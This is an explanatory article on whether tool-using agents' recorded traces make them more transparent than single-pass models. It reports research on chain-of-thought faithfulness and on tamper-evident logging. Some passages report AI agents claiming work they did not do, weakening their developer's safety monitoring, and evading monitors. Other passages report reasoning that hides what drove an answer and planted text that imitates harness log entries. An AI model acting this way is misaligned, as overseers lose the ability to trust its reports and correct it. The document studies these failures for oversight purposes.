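# Tool-using agents with recorded steps compared with single-pass models as a route to transparency

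## Single-pass models, tool-using agents and the meanings of transparency

A *single-pass model* turns an input directly into an answer. An *agent* works through a series of steps, calling other programs along the way, and leaves a record of those steps. Given a chest scan, a single-pass model outputs a finished radiology report, while an agent might run a disease classifier on the scan, outline a suspicious region with a second program, and ask a third a question about one image before writing its report. Developers often offer the agent's record as a kind of transparency, since a doctor who doubts a sentence in the report can look up where it came from. For instance, *RadAgent* (Roschewitz, Styppa and colleagues, 2026) presents a chest CT agent whose reports each come with a "fully inspectable trace" of decisions and tool calls.

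How useful such a record is to the doctor depends on whether the answer relied on the logged results and whether those results are right. An agent can log every call correctly and then write a report that would have been the same without the calls. It can also rely completely on a logged result that is wrong.

### One pass, or a loop

A single-pass model maps the input directly to the final output, with no tool calls and no recorded intermediate results. A language model generates text one token (roughly a word or part of one) at a time, and each token takes one run through the layers of the network, called a forward pass. A 300-word report takes hundreds of forward passes, but the model still counts as single-pass here because every word it writes is part of the answer. Its intermediate computation is held in the network's activations, which are long lists of unlabeled numbers. Surís, Menon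 and Vondrick (2023) write in *ViperGPT* that such models leave "no way to audit the result of each step" when something goes wrong.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) describes reasoning as a search in which each step depends on the current state *s*ₜ, and the search stops once a condition *H*(*x*, *s*ₜ) holds. The number of steps varies from problem to problem. A network with a fixed number of layers cannot run an open-ended number of steps in one forward pass, but it can get around this limit by writing down intermediate results and reading them back. The model may therefore need its written steps to solve a hard problem, but it can probably solve an easy one without them, in which case they may contribute nothing to the answer.

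An agent is a language model in a loop. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes this loop in OpenAI's programming agent. Software around the model, called the *harness*, puts the user's request and a list of available tools into a prompt. The model responds with either a message to the user, which ends the loop, or a written request for a tool call, such as a command to print a file. The harness, not the model, runs the command, then appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop can include hundreds of tool calls before it ends. A *tool* can be any program or separate model that the agent can call in this way, such as a search engine, a calculator or an image cropper.

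One complete run is a *trajectory*:

*x*, *a*₁, *o*₁, *a*₂, *o*₂, …, *y*

Here *x* is the input, *a*₁ the agent's first action, *o*₁ what the tool returned, and *y* the final answer. The *trace* is the stored record of a trajectory, and it may have gaps. The notation follows *CodeV* (Hou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on an agent that crops and enlarges parts of images, except that the answer has its own letter here. *CodeV* treats the answer as the last action, and also counts a written thought as an action that returns nothing.

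The model chooses each action based on everything before it, drawing *a*ₜ from a probability distribution π(*a*ₜ | *x*, *a*₁, *o*₁, …, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ₋₁), and it produces *y* the same way. The original input *x* remains in that expression at every step. An agent that has just enlarged a corner of a photograph usually still has the whole photograph in its input, so it can answer from that even if the enlarged corner contributes nothing. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) describes a possible causal path from the tool action through the returned image to the answer (*T* → *O* → *Y*), and treats the strength of that path as something to measure rather than assume.

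### From module networks to ReAct

Researchers were building answers out of named steps before language-model agents existed. In *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks*, Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2015) assembled a new network for each question from reusable modules. For "Is there a red shape above a circle?", two modules located the red shapes and the circles, a third shifted attention to the area above the circles, a fourth found where that area overlapped with the red shapes, and a fifth checked whether the overlap contained anything. They trained the modules together on questions paired with correct answers.

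That training did not ensure that each module did the job it was named for. Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*. For the sentence "All the dogs are black", the program finds the dogs, finds the black ones among them and compares the two counts. Experts marked what each module should return on 536 examples. The most accurate module network got 71.2 percent of answers right, close to the 71.7 percent of an unstructured model, but its module outputs matched the experts' marks with an F1 score of 0.11. (F1 combines misses and false alarms into one number; the highest possible score in this set-up was 0.89.) In one case the dog-finding module skipped a dog that was not black, because it was also doing the next module's job, yet the final answer was right. The researchers raised the score to 0.47, with a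 2.5-point loss in accuracy, by combining three changes: a simpler counting module with no direct access to the image features, extra training for the finding and filtering modules, and word representations for each module that excluded the words meant for the others.

Later systems used ready-made modules and let a language model write the program. In *Visual Programming* (Gupta and Kembhavi, 2022), GPT-3 writes a few lines of code without seeing the image, and each line calls a module such as a face detector, an image classifier or an arithmetic function. The interpreter then shows the input and output of every line as a "visual rationale", which a user can look through to find the line that failed. Surís and colleagues did much the same in ordinary Python. When asked how many muffins each child can have for it to be fair, their program counts 8 muffins and 2 children and returns 8 // 2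 = 4. They claimed "faithfulness by construction" for this approach. They were right about the step from the intermediate values to the answer, because the interpreter computes the answer from those values, so a different count can change it. But the counts still come from neural networks, which can miscount.

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) prompts a language model to alternate between thoughts, actions and observations, so that it decides on each step after reading the result of the last. A thought is text that changes nothing outside the model. An action uses a small Wikipedia interface to search for a page, look up a string on it, or finish with an answer. RadAgent explicitly follows ReAct, and the Codex loop has the same structure.

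Yao and colleagues argued that the format lets readers tell what the model supplied from its own knowledge and what came from outside. Their evidence was modest, a sample of 200 trajectories that they labelled by hand. Among 50 correct answers per method, they found invented facts or reasoning in three of ReAct's (6 percent) and in seven (14 percent) from a model that reasoned without tools.

The flexible loop also removes the guarantee that the answer depends on the recorded values. In a visual program, the interpreter computes the answer from those values, but in a ReAct loop, the language model writes the answer after the tool outputs have been added to its prompt.

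### Three baselines that writers mix up

"More transparent" is a comparison, and discussions of agents tend to slide between three different things to compare them with.

One possible comparison is with a single-pass model that offers no explanation. CT-Chat, which Roschewitz and colleagues use as their baseline, takes a CT volume and an instruction and produces a report. Even an agent with a poor trace makes more of its process visible than a system like that.

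Another is a single-pass model with an explanation added after the answer. The explanation might be a heat map of the pixels that most affected the answer, or a written justification that the user asks for afterwards. It may well describe accurately what happened, but the answer cannot have depended on it.

The hardest baseline for agents to beat is a reasoning model that writes out its steps before it answers but calls no tools. Its steps come early enough to shape the answer, and a reader can follow them, but the model writes every line itself. Yao and colleagues call this kind of reasoning a "static black box" because the model draws every thought from its own internal representations. An agent's trace differs from a reasoning model's written steps only in that it contains outputs from outside the language model (*o*₁, *o*₂ and so on), so any argument that agents are more transparent has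 to rest on those outputs.

The ReAct experiments are useful here because they test reasoning and tool use separately as well as together. The researchers wrote complete example trajectories, then deleted parts of them to make the other prompts. All four rows below are results from PaLM-540B.

| Prompt | Written thoughts | Tool calls and results | HotpotQA (exact match, %) | FEVER (accuracy, %) |
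|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | no | no | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Chain of thought | yes | no | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Act only | no | yes | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | yes | yes | 27.4 | 60.9 |

HotpotQA contains questions that need two or more Wikipedia passages to answer, and FEVER contains claims to check against Wikipedia. Tools improved accuracy on FEVER and slightly reduced it on HotpotQA. Four systems scored within five points of each other even though they gave readers very different amounts to inspect, so accuracy is a poor guide to how inspectable a system is.

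### An invented example

The following case is invented, and later sections return to it. A patient has a chest CT scan, and an agent receives it with an instruction to write a report.

- *a*₁: call a disease classifier. *o*₁: probability of pleural effusion (fluid between the lung and the chest wall), 0.86.
- *a*₂: call a segmentation program, which marks the fluid in the scan. *o*₂: a marked region of 120 millilitres, all of it on the right.
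- *a*₃: ask an image model about the slice with the most marked fluid. *o*₃: "A small amount of fluid on the right."
- *y*: a report that includes the words "small right pleural effusion".

The tools in the example have real counterparts, but the patient, the numbers and the wording are fictional. RadAgent can call a classifier for eighteen chest conditions, a program that outlines effusions, and a model that answers questions about individual slices. It also needs a separate call to pick the slice, which the example leaves out. The three outputs relate to different words in the finding. The classifier's number applies only to "effusion" and gives no side or size, so "right" and "small" have to come from the other two tools.

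### Five questions about one answer

A reader of that report could ask five things about the finding.

1. Are the steps visible? Someone can open the trace and find three calls and three outputs.
2. Is the record accurate? The calls took place as written, they returned those outputs, and any reasons the agent gave for its choices were the real ones.
3. Do the steps *support* the answer? The outputs are good evidence for "small", for "right" and for "effusion".
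4. Did the answer *depend* on the steps? If the segmentation program had marked nothing, the report would have come out differently.
5. Is the answer correct? The patient has a small right pleural effusion.

A yes on one line of this list does not imply a yes on the next. Published cases provide counterexamples at every step.

Visible steps can misrepresent the process. Anyone reading the program would have expected the dog-finding module to return all the dogs, but it did not. Even an accurate record can fail to support the answer. Hou and colleagues studied two image agents that crop a photograph before answering, and in about half of the correct answers, no crop showed the object in question. The log accurately recorded crops of the wrong place. The researchers suspect that the models were guessing from cues in the text, such as the answer options.

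It is harder to spot when a recorded step supports an answer that doesn't depend on it, because the trace looks correct. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) had language models check factual claims by first answering a set of yes-or-no sub-questions, with a fixed rule that turns those answers into a verdict. The verdicts mostly agreed with the sub-answers. But when the researchers flipped sub-answers and asked for the verdict again, the models often failed to follow the change. They could reach the right verdict about 82 percent of the time without any sub-questions, so they had another route to it. In *Reframe*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2026) use the term "observation neglect" for the same problem with tools, where an agent gets a result that leaves its later reasoning largely unaffected.

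Finally, an answer can depend on its steps and still be wrong. If the detector in the muffin program had missed one muffin, the program would have computed 7 // 2 = 3, and that result would have followed fully from the recorded counts.

The items on the list don't imply one another in the other direction either. A single-pass model can be correct with no visible steps, and a crop of the wrong object can influence an answer without supporting it. Nwadike and colleagues similarly distinguish between whether a model relied on its steps, whether the steps are sound, and whether the answer is right.

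The five questions also have to be answered in different ways. Anyone with the trace can see whether there are steps, and a person who reads CT scans can judge whether the outputs support the wording. Doctors whose hospital gives them only the trace can answer only these two questions. Testing whether the record is accurate requires a second source, such as a log that the harness keeps independently of what the model writes. Testing whether the answer depends on a recorded step requires an *intervention*, which means editing, removing or replacing that step, rerunning the agent and seeing whether the answer changes. Checking whether the answer is correct requires evidence from outside the system, such as a radiologist's own reading of the scan.

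### Four meanings of "faithfulness"

Researchers who study these questions mostly write about *faithfulness*, which loosely means how well a stated process matches the real one. They measure at least four different things under that name.

- For Roschewitz and colleagues, a result is faithful if a hint planted in the prompt changed the finding and the report or trace mentions the hint.
- For Hou and colleagues, tool use is faithful if a returned crop contains the object that the question asks about.
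- For Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, a model is faithful if what it writes after a crop agrees with what the crop shows.
- For Somov and colleagues, a model is faithful if its answer follows an edited intermediate step.

The planted hint tests whether the record is accurate about what drove the answer. Checking that the crop contains the object tests support, and editing a step tests dependence. Checking that the agent reads the crop correctly falls between support and dependence, because an agent that misreads good evidence has it in its trace but cannot use it properly. None of the four tests measures whether the final answer is correct.

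A system can do well on one measure and badly on another. Hou and colleagues trained their agent, CodeV, by rewarding crops that show the right object, and its score on their measure rose. But when Zhao and colleagues gave the same agent crops that did contain the object, in almost nine out of ten cases it then wrote that the object was not there.

Even papers that share a definition may not report comparable numbers, because they may use different methods to judge whether a trace "mentions" a hint. A program that searches for matching words will classify traces differently from a language model acting as judge. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) concludes that faithfulness, as researchers now measure it, is a family of related quantities whose values depend heavily on the measurement method. It warns against comparing figures across papers that used different classifiers.

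## What the trace records and who writes it

The trace in the effusion example contained only three calls and three outputs. To check a finding against it months later, a doctor would need more detail about each step and a way to tell which entries came from the harness and which the model wrote about itself.

### One logged step

Take the call to the segmentation program, which returned a region of 120 millilitres on the right. A full record of that step could include:

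- the tool, and the arguments the model supplied (which scan, what to outline)
- the raw output, meaning the outlined region itself as well as the volume
- any error message, and any retry that followed
- the start and end times, from the harness's clock
- the version of the segmentation program, and of the language model that requested the call
- the later steps that received the output

Even a complete log of tool output may not show what the model read. When a run gets long, many harnesses replace the older turns with a summary to save space. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, cite a test in which such summaries kept on average only 17 percent of the constraints that users had set. If the harness had summarised the run just before the agent wrote its report, the log would still contain the 120 millilitre figure, but the model might have been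 working from a summary that left it out. So the harness needs to record what the model received as well as what the tool returned.

The version field may be wrong when a hospital rents its language model through another company's API. The hospital can log the model name that the company gives, but the company could be running something else. In *AgentTrace*, Zhao, Wu and Zhang (2026) tested for such swaps by having agents copy awkward strings into a tool call and comparing the resulting errors and repairs with profiles of six known models. They identified the right model 96 percent of the time with 50 strings per trial, even though the substitutes had instructions to claim to be GPT-4o, and 65 percent of the time with a single string. The method only works if the real model is among the candidates, so most users still have to rely on the provider for the correct name.

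Many developers already log agents with OpenTelemetry, an open standard that describes a program's activity as timed operations called spans. Its spans for generative AI hold timestamps, component roles and an identifier for each tool call. According to Shah and Kathrotia, they don't record how far to trust the source of each piece of content or what a summary left out. They tested 240 runs, half of them with a planted fault. They traced the fault to the right step in 10.8 percent of the faulty runs using OpenTelemetry-style spans, and in 98.3 percent using their own fuller records. When they removed the links showing which content came from where, the rate for the fuller records fell to 48.3 percent. These figures wouldn't reliably predict results for a hospital's logs, because the researchers planted the faults at exactly the handoffs that the extra fields describe.

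### Entries from the harness and entries from the model

The harness runs the segmentation program, so it can record that the program ran and what it returned. Everything the model adds to the trace is text. Before writing the report, the agent might write "I reviewed every slice on the right side", and the trace would include that sentence alongside the tool outputs. The sentence is evidence only that the model wrote it, and the trace would need a harness entry for each slice to show that the agent had looked at them.

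The model writes each tool call, and the harness executes it. The log is good evidence that the call took place with the recorded arguments, but any reason given for the call is the model's own account and may be inaccurate. The model also writes the final report, and agents sometimes report work they did not do.

In *StructureClaw*, Qin, Gu and colleagues (2026) built this distinction into an agent for structural engineers. The agent turns a request into a computer model of a beam or frame, checks the model, runs it through a solver and writes a report. The system stores the output of each step separately, with a record of the tool call that produced it. A report never counts as evidence that an analysis took place. If it contains a numerical claim, the trace must also contain a solver result or a record of a check.

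*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agent records, sorts the links in a trace by origin. The harness produces *instrumented* links. A person or another model adds *inferred* links afterwards, for instance by judging that a passage supports a claim. The agent itself asserts *declared* links, such as the citations in its report. The survey treats declared links as the weakest of the three.

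Text can also imitate a harness entry. For example, a web page might contain a line that looks like a harness label marking the page as a trusted source. Shah and Kathrotia describe a study in which one planted line defeated a simple source check on most of the runs the check would otherwise have flagged. The fix was to ignore such labels inside the output and match each result to the call the harness had issued.

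### A graph of the run

A log lists events in order, but the order doesn't show which result a finding came from. Wang and colleagues therefore convert the log into a graph. Some nodes hold content, such as a tool output or a sentence in the report, and others are events, such as a tool call. A typical log line combines the two, so they have to split it. For example, the segmentation call becomes one node and the 120-millilitre region another, with a labelled edge between them.

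The survey defines nine labels. The table applies them to the effusion case, with a few invented events where the original has no example.

| Relation | Example | How to establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Generate | The segmentation call produced the 120 ml region | Read the harness log |
| Use | The report-writing step had all three outputs in its prompt | Read the harness log |
| Update | A corrected report replaces the first one | Read the log, if the store keeps versions |
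| Trigger | The classifier's 0.86 caused the agent to call the segmentation program | Change the result and rerun |
| Depend-on | The marked region determined which slice the agent asked about | Change the result and rerun |
| Derive | "Small" in the report restates "a small amount" from the image model | Compare the contents |
| Support | 120 ml on the right is good evidence for "right" | Judge the contents |
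| Contradict | The image model finds no fluid where the segmentation program marked some | Judge the contents |
| Invalidate | A later notice that the scan belongs to another patient withdraws the finding | Judge the contents, the authority of the source and the timing |

Use, Generate and Derive come unchanged from PROV-DM, a data model that the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2013 for describing how people and programs produce data. PROV-DM has no counterpart to Support or Contradict, because it describes how things came about and does not compare their content.

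The harness can log Use automatically, but in an agent loop this reveals very little, because every output is in the prompt and each later step "uses" all the earlier ones, whether or not they make a difference. The informative relations are Trigger, which concerns whether a step happened at all, and Depend-on, which concerns how it went. Together they cover what the previous section called dependence. Finding either one takes an experiment, unless the harness itself started the step in response to an event.

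### Influence without support

Suppose the segmentation program had crashed, and the agent had gone straight from the classifier's 0.86 to a report of a "large pleural effusion". If someone reran the last step with 0.55 in place of 0.86 and the agent wrote "small", the reported size would clearly depend on the classifier's output. But that output wouldn't justify the reported size, because it is the probability that there is any fluid at all, and a small effusion can be just as easy to recognise as a large one.

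In the graph, the writing step has a Use edge and a Depend-on edge to the value 0.86. That value has a Support edge to "effusion" but none to "large".

For readers who mainly want to know whether the evidence backs the claims, Wang and colleagues define a *projection*, π, which reduces the full graph *G* to a support view π(*G*). It works as follows:

1. Keep every Support, Contradict, Invalidate and Derive edge.
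2. Drop every Use, Generate, Update, Trigger and Depend-on edge.
3. Add a "support-candidate" edge from a piece of evidence to a claim if content could have passed from one to the other through the agent's steps, and the graph has no Support or Invalidate edge between them yet.

In the crashed run, the projection drops the Depend-on edge and adds a candidate edge from 0.86 to "large". The support view shows a link that someone still needs to judge, but not that the choice of "large" depended on 0.86. Very different runs can produce the same support view, so nobody can reconstruct the run from it.

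Under this definition, if the agent cites the classifier as its source for "large", the citation enters the graph as a declared Support edge, which is enough to stop the projection from adding a candidate. The edge still carries its origin, but software that hid the origin would display the agent's own citation as if someone had checked it.

### How much of this exists

Wang and colleagues started from fifteen works and followed citations in both directions until nothing new met their criteria. This gave them 71 works: 51 peer-reviewed papers, 17 preprints and 3 standards. They rated the works jointly, without a second independent rater, and they acknowledge that a kind of work missing from their tables may still exist.

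They found that few systems record detailed provenance and use it for more than one purpose. Tools that check citations mostly compare the final answer with retrieved documents and ignore the rest of the run. Security tools track data into the arguments of a tool call, but often don't check whether the evidence supports a claim.

The survey also found no benchmark that tests the complete chain, from evidence and tool outputs to the final answer and any later repairs. None of the 25 entries in its catalogue got the top rating for provenance relations, which required publishing correct labels for at least three of the nine relations. Those that labelled any covered just one, such as Support in citation benchmarks. A developer who claims that an agent's trace is complete therefore has no standard test to back this up. The survey lists "trace completeness" as a proposed measure without an agreed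 definition.

No system in the survey's main comparison has a reported way to detect whether someone altered a trace after the run. That may be fine for a developer debugging their own agent, but it is a problem if a hospital has to rely on a log that the agent's vendor controls.

### Protecting the log

An agent that can run commands on the machine that stores the log may be able to alter it. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring in two cases, so the log needs to be somewhere the agent cannot reach. Shah and Kathrotia have the harness append each record to a separate store that the agent has no permission to change.

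A *hash chain* makes later changes detectable. A hash function turns any text into a short string that changes completely if the text changes at all. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), an authorization system for agents, each log entry *r*ₙ gets a hash that also covers its position and the hash before it:

*h*ₙ = SHA-256(*h*ₙ₋₁, *n*, *r*ₙ)

If someone changes the logged volume from 120 to 20 millilitres, the entry's hash no longer matches its contents, and replacing the hash breaks the link to the next entry. A checker recomputes the chain from the beginning and reports the first break. The prototype in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) works in much the same way.

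Someone who controls the whole log can still recompute every hash after making a change. To catch this, an outside party needs a copy of the latest hash from before the change. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) can publish these hashes on a public ledger. Shah and Kathrotia report that it detected edited, deleted and reordered entries in synthetic tests, and that logging an event took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes. This overhead is small, so it is a weak reason to leave out such protection.

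Keeping a trace need not compromise privacy. *aiAuthZ* can erase the encrypted contents of old entries without breaking the hash chain, because the hashes cover digests of the contents. A hospital could delete patient data this way and still show that a decision took place.

A hash chain protects entries only after the harness has written them. It cannot reveal an action the agent took through an unlogged channel, and a valid hash does not show that a statement by the model is true.

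### What the trace leaves out

Even a perfectly preserved trace records only the model's inputs and outputs, not its internal computation. Some providers also hide the model's written reasoning.

The trace also doesn't show what happens inside each tool. All three tools in the effusion example could be neural networks. The log records the classifier's 0.86 but not what in the scan produced it. In a sense, the agent has replaced one opaque model with several smaller ones, with readable outputs between them. Those outputs help a doctor find which part failed, but not why.

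A trace also doesn't normally list the options the agent passed over, which might have included comparing the scan with one from last year. Wang and colleagues label evidence that was available but supports no claim in the answer, but this label doesn't cover a tool the agent never called. A reader can detect that kind of omission only if the log includes a list of what the agent was supposed to do. Shah and Kathrotia cite a coding benchmark on which agents failed to do something required more often than they did something forbidden.

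When an agent hands a task to a subagent with its own prompt and tools, the subagent's work may be stored elsewhere, and the main trace may contain only the paragraph the subagent returned. To follow a claim to its source, a reader also needs the subagent's trace and a record of exactly what passed between the two agents.

Qin and colleagues' traces show whether an action occurred, whether the expected product exists and whether it passed the built-in checks. They write that the traces are "not by themselves proof of engineering correctness". The traces don't reveal unrecorded reasoning or establish that the checks catch every error.

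In their experiments, agents given only generic guidance produced a structural model in 87.0 percent of 1,350 runs, but the model matched the reference in only 25.0 percent of runs. With the full system, the figures were 93.7 and 84.1 percent. The matching was strict and could reject a valid alternative design, so not every mismatch was an engineering error. Still, someone who checked only that the modelling step had taken place would have greatly overestimated how well the generic agents performed.

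### Rerunning a recorded step

One way to check a logged result is to run the step again. This works well for an ordinary program if someone has kept the input and the exact version. Qin and colleagues solved each of their reference models at least twice with the engineering program OpenSees, changing the solution method and the order of the inputs. They accepted a reference only if the results agreed to within 10⁻¹⁰.

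Language models are much less repeatable. The same researchers ran every task three times with the models set to temperature 0, which makes a model choose the most probable next token. With the full system, 26.9 percent of task-model combinations passed on some attempts and failed on others. Some of these failures may have been timeouts, which the benchmark counts as failures, but a single rerun is still weak evidence about what the model would normally do.

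Other steps cannot be repeated because a web page may have new text, a database may have new entries, or the provider may have updated the model. An agent that works from screenshots cannot retake yesterday's. The harness can avoid part of this problem by saving the raw output, so that a rerun uses the stored result instead of calling the tool again. But screenshots take up a lot of storage. Shah and Kathrotia estimate that a thousand of them need hundreds of megabytes or more, compared with about half a megabyte for a thousand text records.

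Even the complete prompt may leave out part of the model's input. Servers often cache the model's intermediate values for earlier text to avoid computing them again. Shah and Kathrotia describe a study in which an agent abandoned a line of work and the harness removed it from the prompt, but the server kept the cached values. Those values changed a later decision in 25 of 63 cases. Clearing and rebuilding the cache fixed all 25, but the logged prompt would not have shown a reader the cause.

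Wang and colleagues recommend that developers whose agents will be audited log each step rather than each token. Logging every token makes the file bigger without adding the missing relations, because more detail about one run doesn't show what would have happened with a different tool result. They recommend putting the remaining resources into the ability to rerun steps and a fixed procedure for judging whether the evidence supports each claim.

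## Whether the reasoning between tool calls states what drove the answer

After the classifier returns 0.86, the agent in the effusion example might write "The classifier suggests fluid, so I will measure how much there is" and then call the segmentation program. A doctor reading the trace would probably take that sentence as the reason for the call. That may well be the reason, but the harness can confirm only that the agent made the call.

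Researchers have therefore tested indirectly whether written reasoning mentions what drove the answer. Most of their experiments studied the written reasoning, or *chain of thought*, of language models that answer questions without tools. An agent's reasoning comes from the same kind of model, so the results probably apply to agents too, though the evidence is indirect. The next section covers a version of the main test that uses chest CT reports.

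### The planted-hint test

The test adds a known influence to the prompt and then looks for it in the reasoning.

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say A.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to another option, for example a line saying that a professor favours C.
3. Keep only the cases where the answer moves to C.
4. Count how often the reasoning in those cases mentions the hint.

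The result is a rate of *acknowledgement*. The two prompts differ only in the hint, so the hint probably causes most switches. But models sometimes change their answers by chance, and a careful version of the test corrects for this.

The idea that a model's stated reasoning can omit what drove its answer goes back to Turpin and colleagues' *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, an essay critical of how people use this research, the study used sets of similar cases that differed in a biasing feature. The feature affected the answers but never appeared in the reasoning.

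In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues ran the hint test on models trained to reason at length. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. Anthropic, where the work took place, reported that the rate was lower on average for harder questions.

These percentages depend on the choice of hints. *Lie to Me* (2026) uses the same six kinds as Chen and colleagues, including an expert's opinion, an answer key hidden in metadata, and a reordering of the options that always puts the target first. But it words them more explicitly. For instance, the professor whose opinion it quotes has credentials and refers to a "well-established answer". According to the paper, this may make models follow and mention the hints more often, so its rates aren't directly comparable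 with the 2025 ones.

Researchers also dispute what it means when the reasoning doesn't mention a hint. Suppose a hint towards C leads the model to consider C first, and it finds a plausible argument for C and stops there. The argument did produce the answer, even though it leaves out the hint that led the model to consider C. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, found evidence that unmentioned hints can change the answer through the written reasoning in this way. In some models, more than half of the chains of thought that failed the hint test passed other measures of faithfulness. Models also mentioned hints much more often, up to 90 percent of the time in some settings, when they were allowed to generate more text.

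I think this is a good reason not to dismiss such reasoning as decoration. It is less reassuring to a doctor who has one stored trace of ordinary length and wants to know whether something outside the scan influenced the finding.

### Results on newer models

In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, Dhoot and Hao (2026) tested eleven models from six families. Each model got 60 difficult science questions that it could answer correctly at least sometimes. They measured how often a model picked the hinted wrong answer without mentioning the hint, then subtracted how often it picked that answer when given no hint. For simple hints, the difference ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b to 38 for GPT-5.5. These are shares of all the questions, whereas Chen and colleagues' percentages cover only cases where the hint changed the answer.

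Models ranked differently on how often they followed hints and how often they left those hints out of their reasoning. Gemini 3 Flash followed simple hints most often but was in the middle of the group for leaving them out. GPT-5.5 left them out most often but followed them only moderately often. A developer who reports a single combined rate would hide this difference.

Developers also measure *monitorability*, how accurately a reader of the reasoning can predict some property of the model's behaviour, such as whether a hint influenced it. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra as reporting "a substantial decrease" compared with previous models. OpenAI cautions in its safety overview that its evidence of Astra evading monitors comes largely from tests that instruct the model to do so, and that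 the risk may mostly affect tasks that need little reasoning. Still, a newer and more capable model does not necessarily write more informative reasoning.

### When the model has to work something out

A hint such as "the answer is C" takes no working out, so a model can use it without mentioning it, and it is not very surprising when the reasoning leaves it out. This applies even when the question is hard, which may be why models did not mention hints more often on harder questions in the 2025 results.

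*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested what happens when the hint is hard to use. The experiment used maths problems with whole-number answers, which are much harder to guess than multiple-choice options. It kept only problems that a model got wrong in all ten attempts without the hint, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the hint.

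The researchers wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One was a fake software update that gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. They measured how likely the model was to decode each clue without writing anything down, and classed the clue as requiring written reasoning if the probability was 1 percent or less. They tested Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B.

They then judged the reasoning by two standards. Under *strict faithfulness*, the model had to acknowledge that it used a clue. Under *relaxed faithfulness*, it could instead show every major step of decoding the clue. For example, if the clue is "7 + 8 * 2" and the model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2 and adding 7, it fails the strict standard because it gives a false source, but passes the relaxed one because it shows the calculation.

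The models were unreliable by the strict standard, even on complex clues. Under the relaxed standard, METR found only three plausible failures in 21,272 runs where the clue required written reasoning.

METR also gave OpenAI's o3 each problem with the model's reasoning and answer, but not the prompt, and asked whether the model had used a clue. It caught 99.3 percent of the runs that used one and correctly cleared 96.2 percent of those that didn't. It caught about 99 percent even when the models could decode the clue without writing anything. So reasoning can reveal that a model used a clue without ever stating it, perhaps because the model reaches the answer without solving the problem.

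These numbers have two limitations. First, without special prompting, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ignored many of the clues more than 85 percent of the time, so METR used a rather unnatural prompt to make the models follow them. That prompt may also have made the models discuss the clues more. Second, most of the detector's alarms would be false for rare behaviour, about 97 of every 100 if one run in a thousand used a clue.

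Dhoot and Hao found a similar pattern without pushing the models to use the hints. Their complex hints included "the correct answer is the letter (X + D) mod 4", with A as 0, B as 1 and so on. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, and the answer is C. The rate at which models followed a hint without mentioning it was at most 5 points above the baseline for complex hints, compared with 38 for simple ones. This experiment can't rule out that the models were simply less willing to follow complex hints.

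Which tasks require written reasoning also depends on the model. Most of the eleven models needed it to multiply large numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not. A hospital that trusts an agent's written reasoning because the agent needs it for the task could therefore lose that guarantee when it upgrades the agent. In a follow-up with more kinds of puzzle, the models often explained how they had used a hint even when they could have decoded it without written reasoning. Dhoot and Hao suspect that training encourages this habit, in which case different training might remove it.

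### Influences that never get a sentence

Even when a model needs its reasoning for the task as a whole, that reasoning can leave out something that affected the result. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) showed this with medical diagnosis. In one task, a model had to choose among ten thyroid conditions using 22 facts about a patient, such as age, sex and laboratory values.

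For each fact, they compared the share of correct answers with the fact in the prompt, *p*₁, and the share after they deleted the sentence containing it, *p*₀. They calculated

*R* = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁

If a model is right 50 percent of the time when the prompt gives the patient's sex and 40 percent when it doesn't, *R* is 0.2. The patient's sex must then have influenced at least a fifth of the correct answers, assuming the model would get no more than 40 percent right without its influence. Reasoning that reports the important influences should therefore use the patient's sex at least that often. A separate language model judged whether the reasoning used it, and merely restating the fact didn't count.

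The researchers restricted the main result to cases where the model had less than a 1 percent chance of giving the correct diagnosis without reasoning first, so it could not have settled on the diagnosis first and then written the reasoning to justify it. For Qwen3-8B, the patient's sex influenced at least 19 percent of the correct answers on average, and a medication field called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24 percent. The reasoning almost never presented either as a factor.

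The researchers tested whether the model worked through the laboratory values in writing and then adjusted for sex only at the end, without mentioning it. They took reasoning written without the fact and found the earliest point where the model had settled on an answer. At that point they added the fact to the prompt, kept the internal state of the earlier reasoning fixed, and measured how much the answer's probability changed. The change was only about 7 percent of the full effect for sex and 14 percent for the thyroxine field, so most of the influence must have come through the reasoning, even though the text didn't mention it.

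This is compatible with METR's result. A model that has to decode a formula needs several steps to do it, and those steps appear in the text, whereas a patient's sex can slightly shift many steps that are about something else. Bürger and colleagues suggest that reasoning becomes informative about a factor when the model has to spend enough consecutive steps on it, but they have not yet tested this.

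If the agent in the effusion example had to convert units to get from the scan to 120 millilitres, a doctor could reasonably expect to see the conversion in the trace. But if the patient's age made the agent more inclined to write "small", age might never appear there, so the doctor shouldn't take its absence as evidence that it had no effect.

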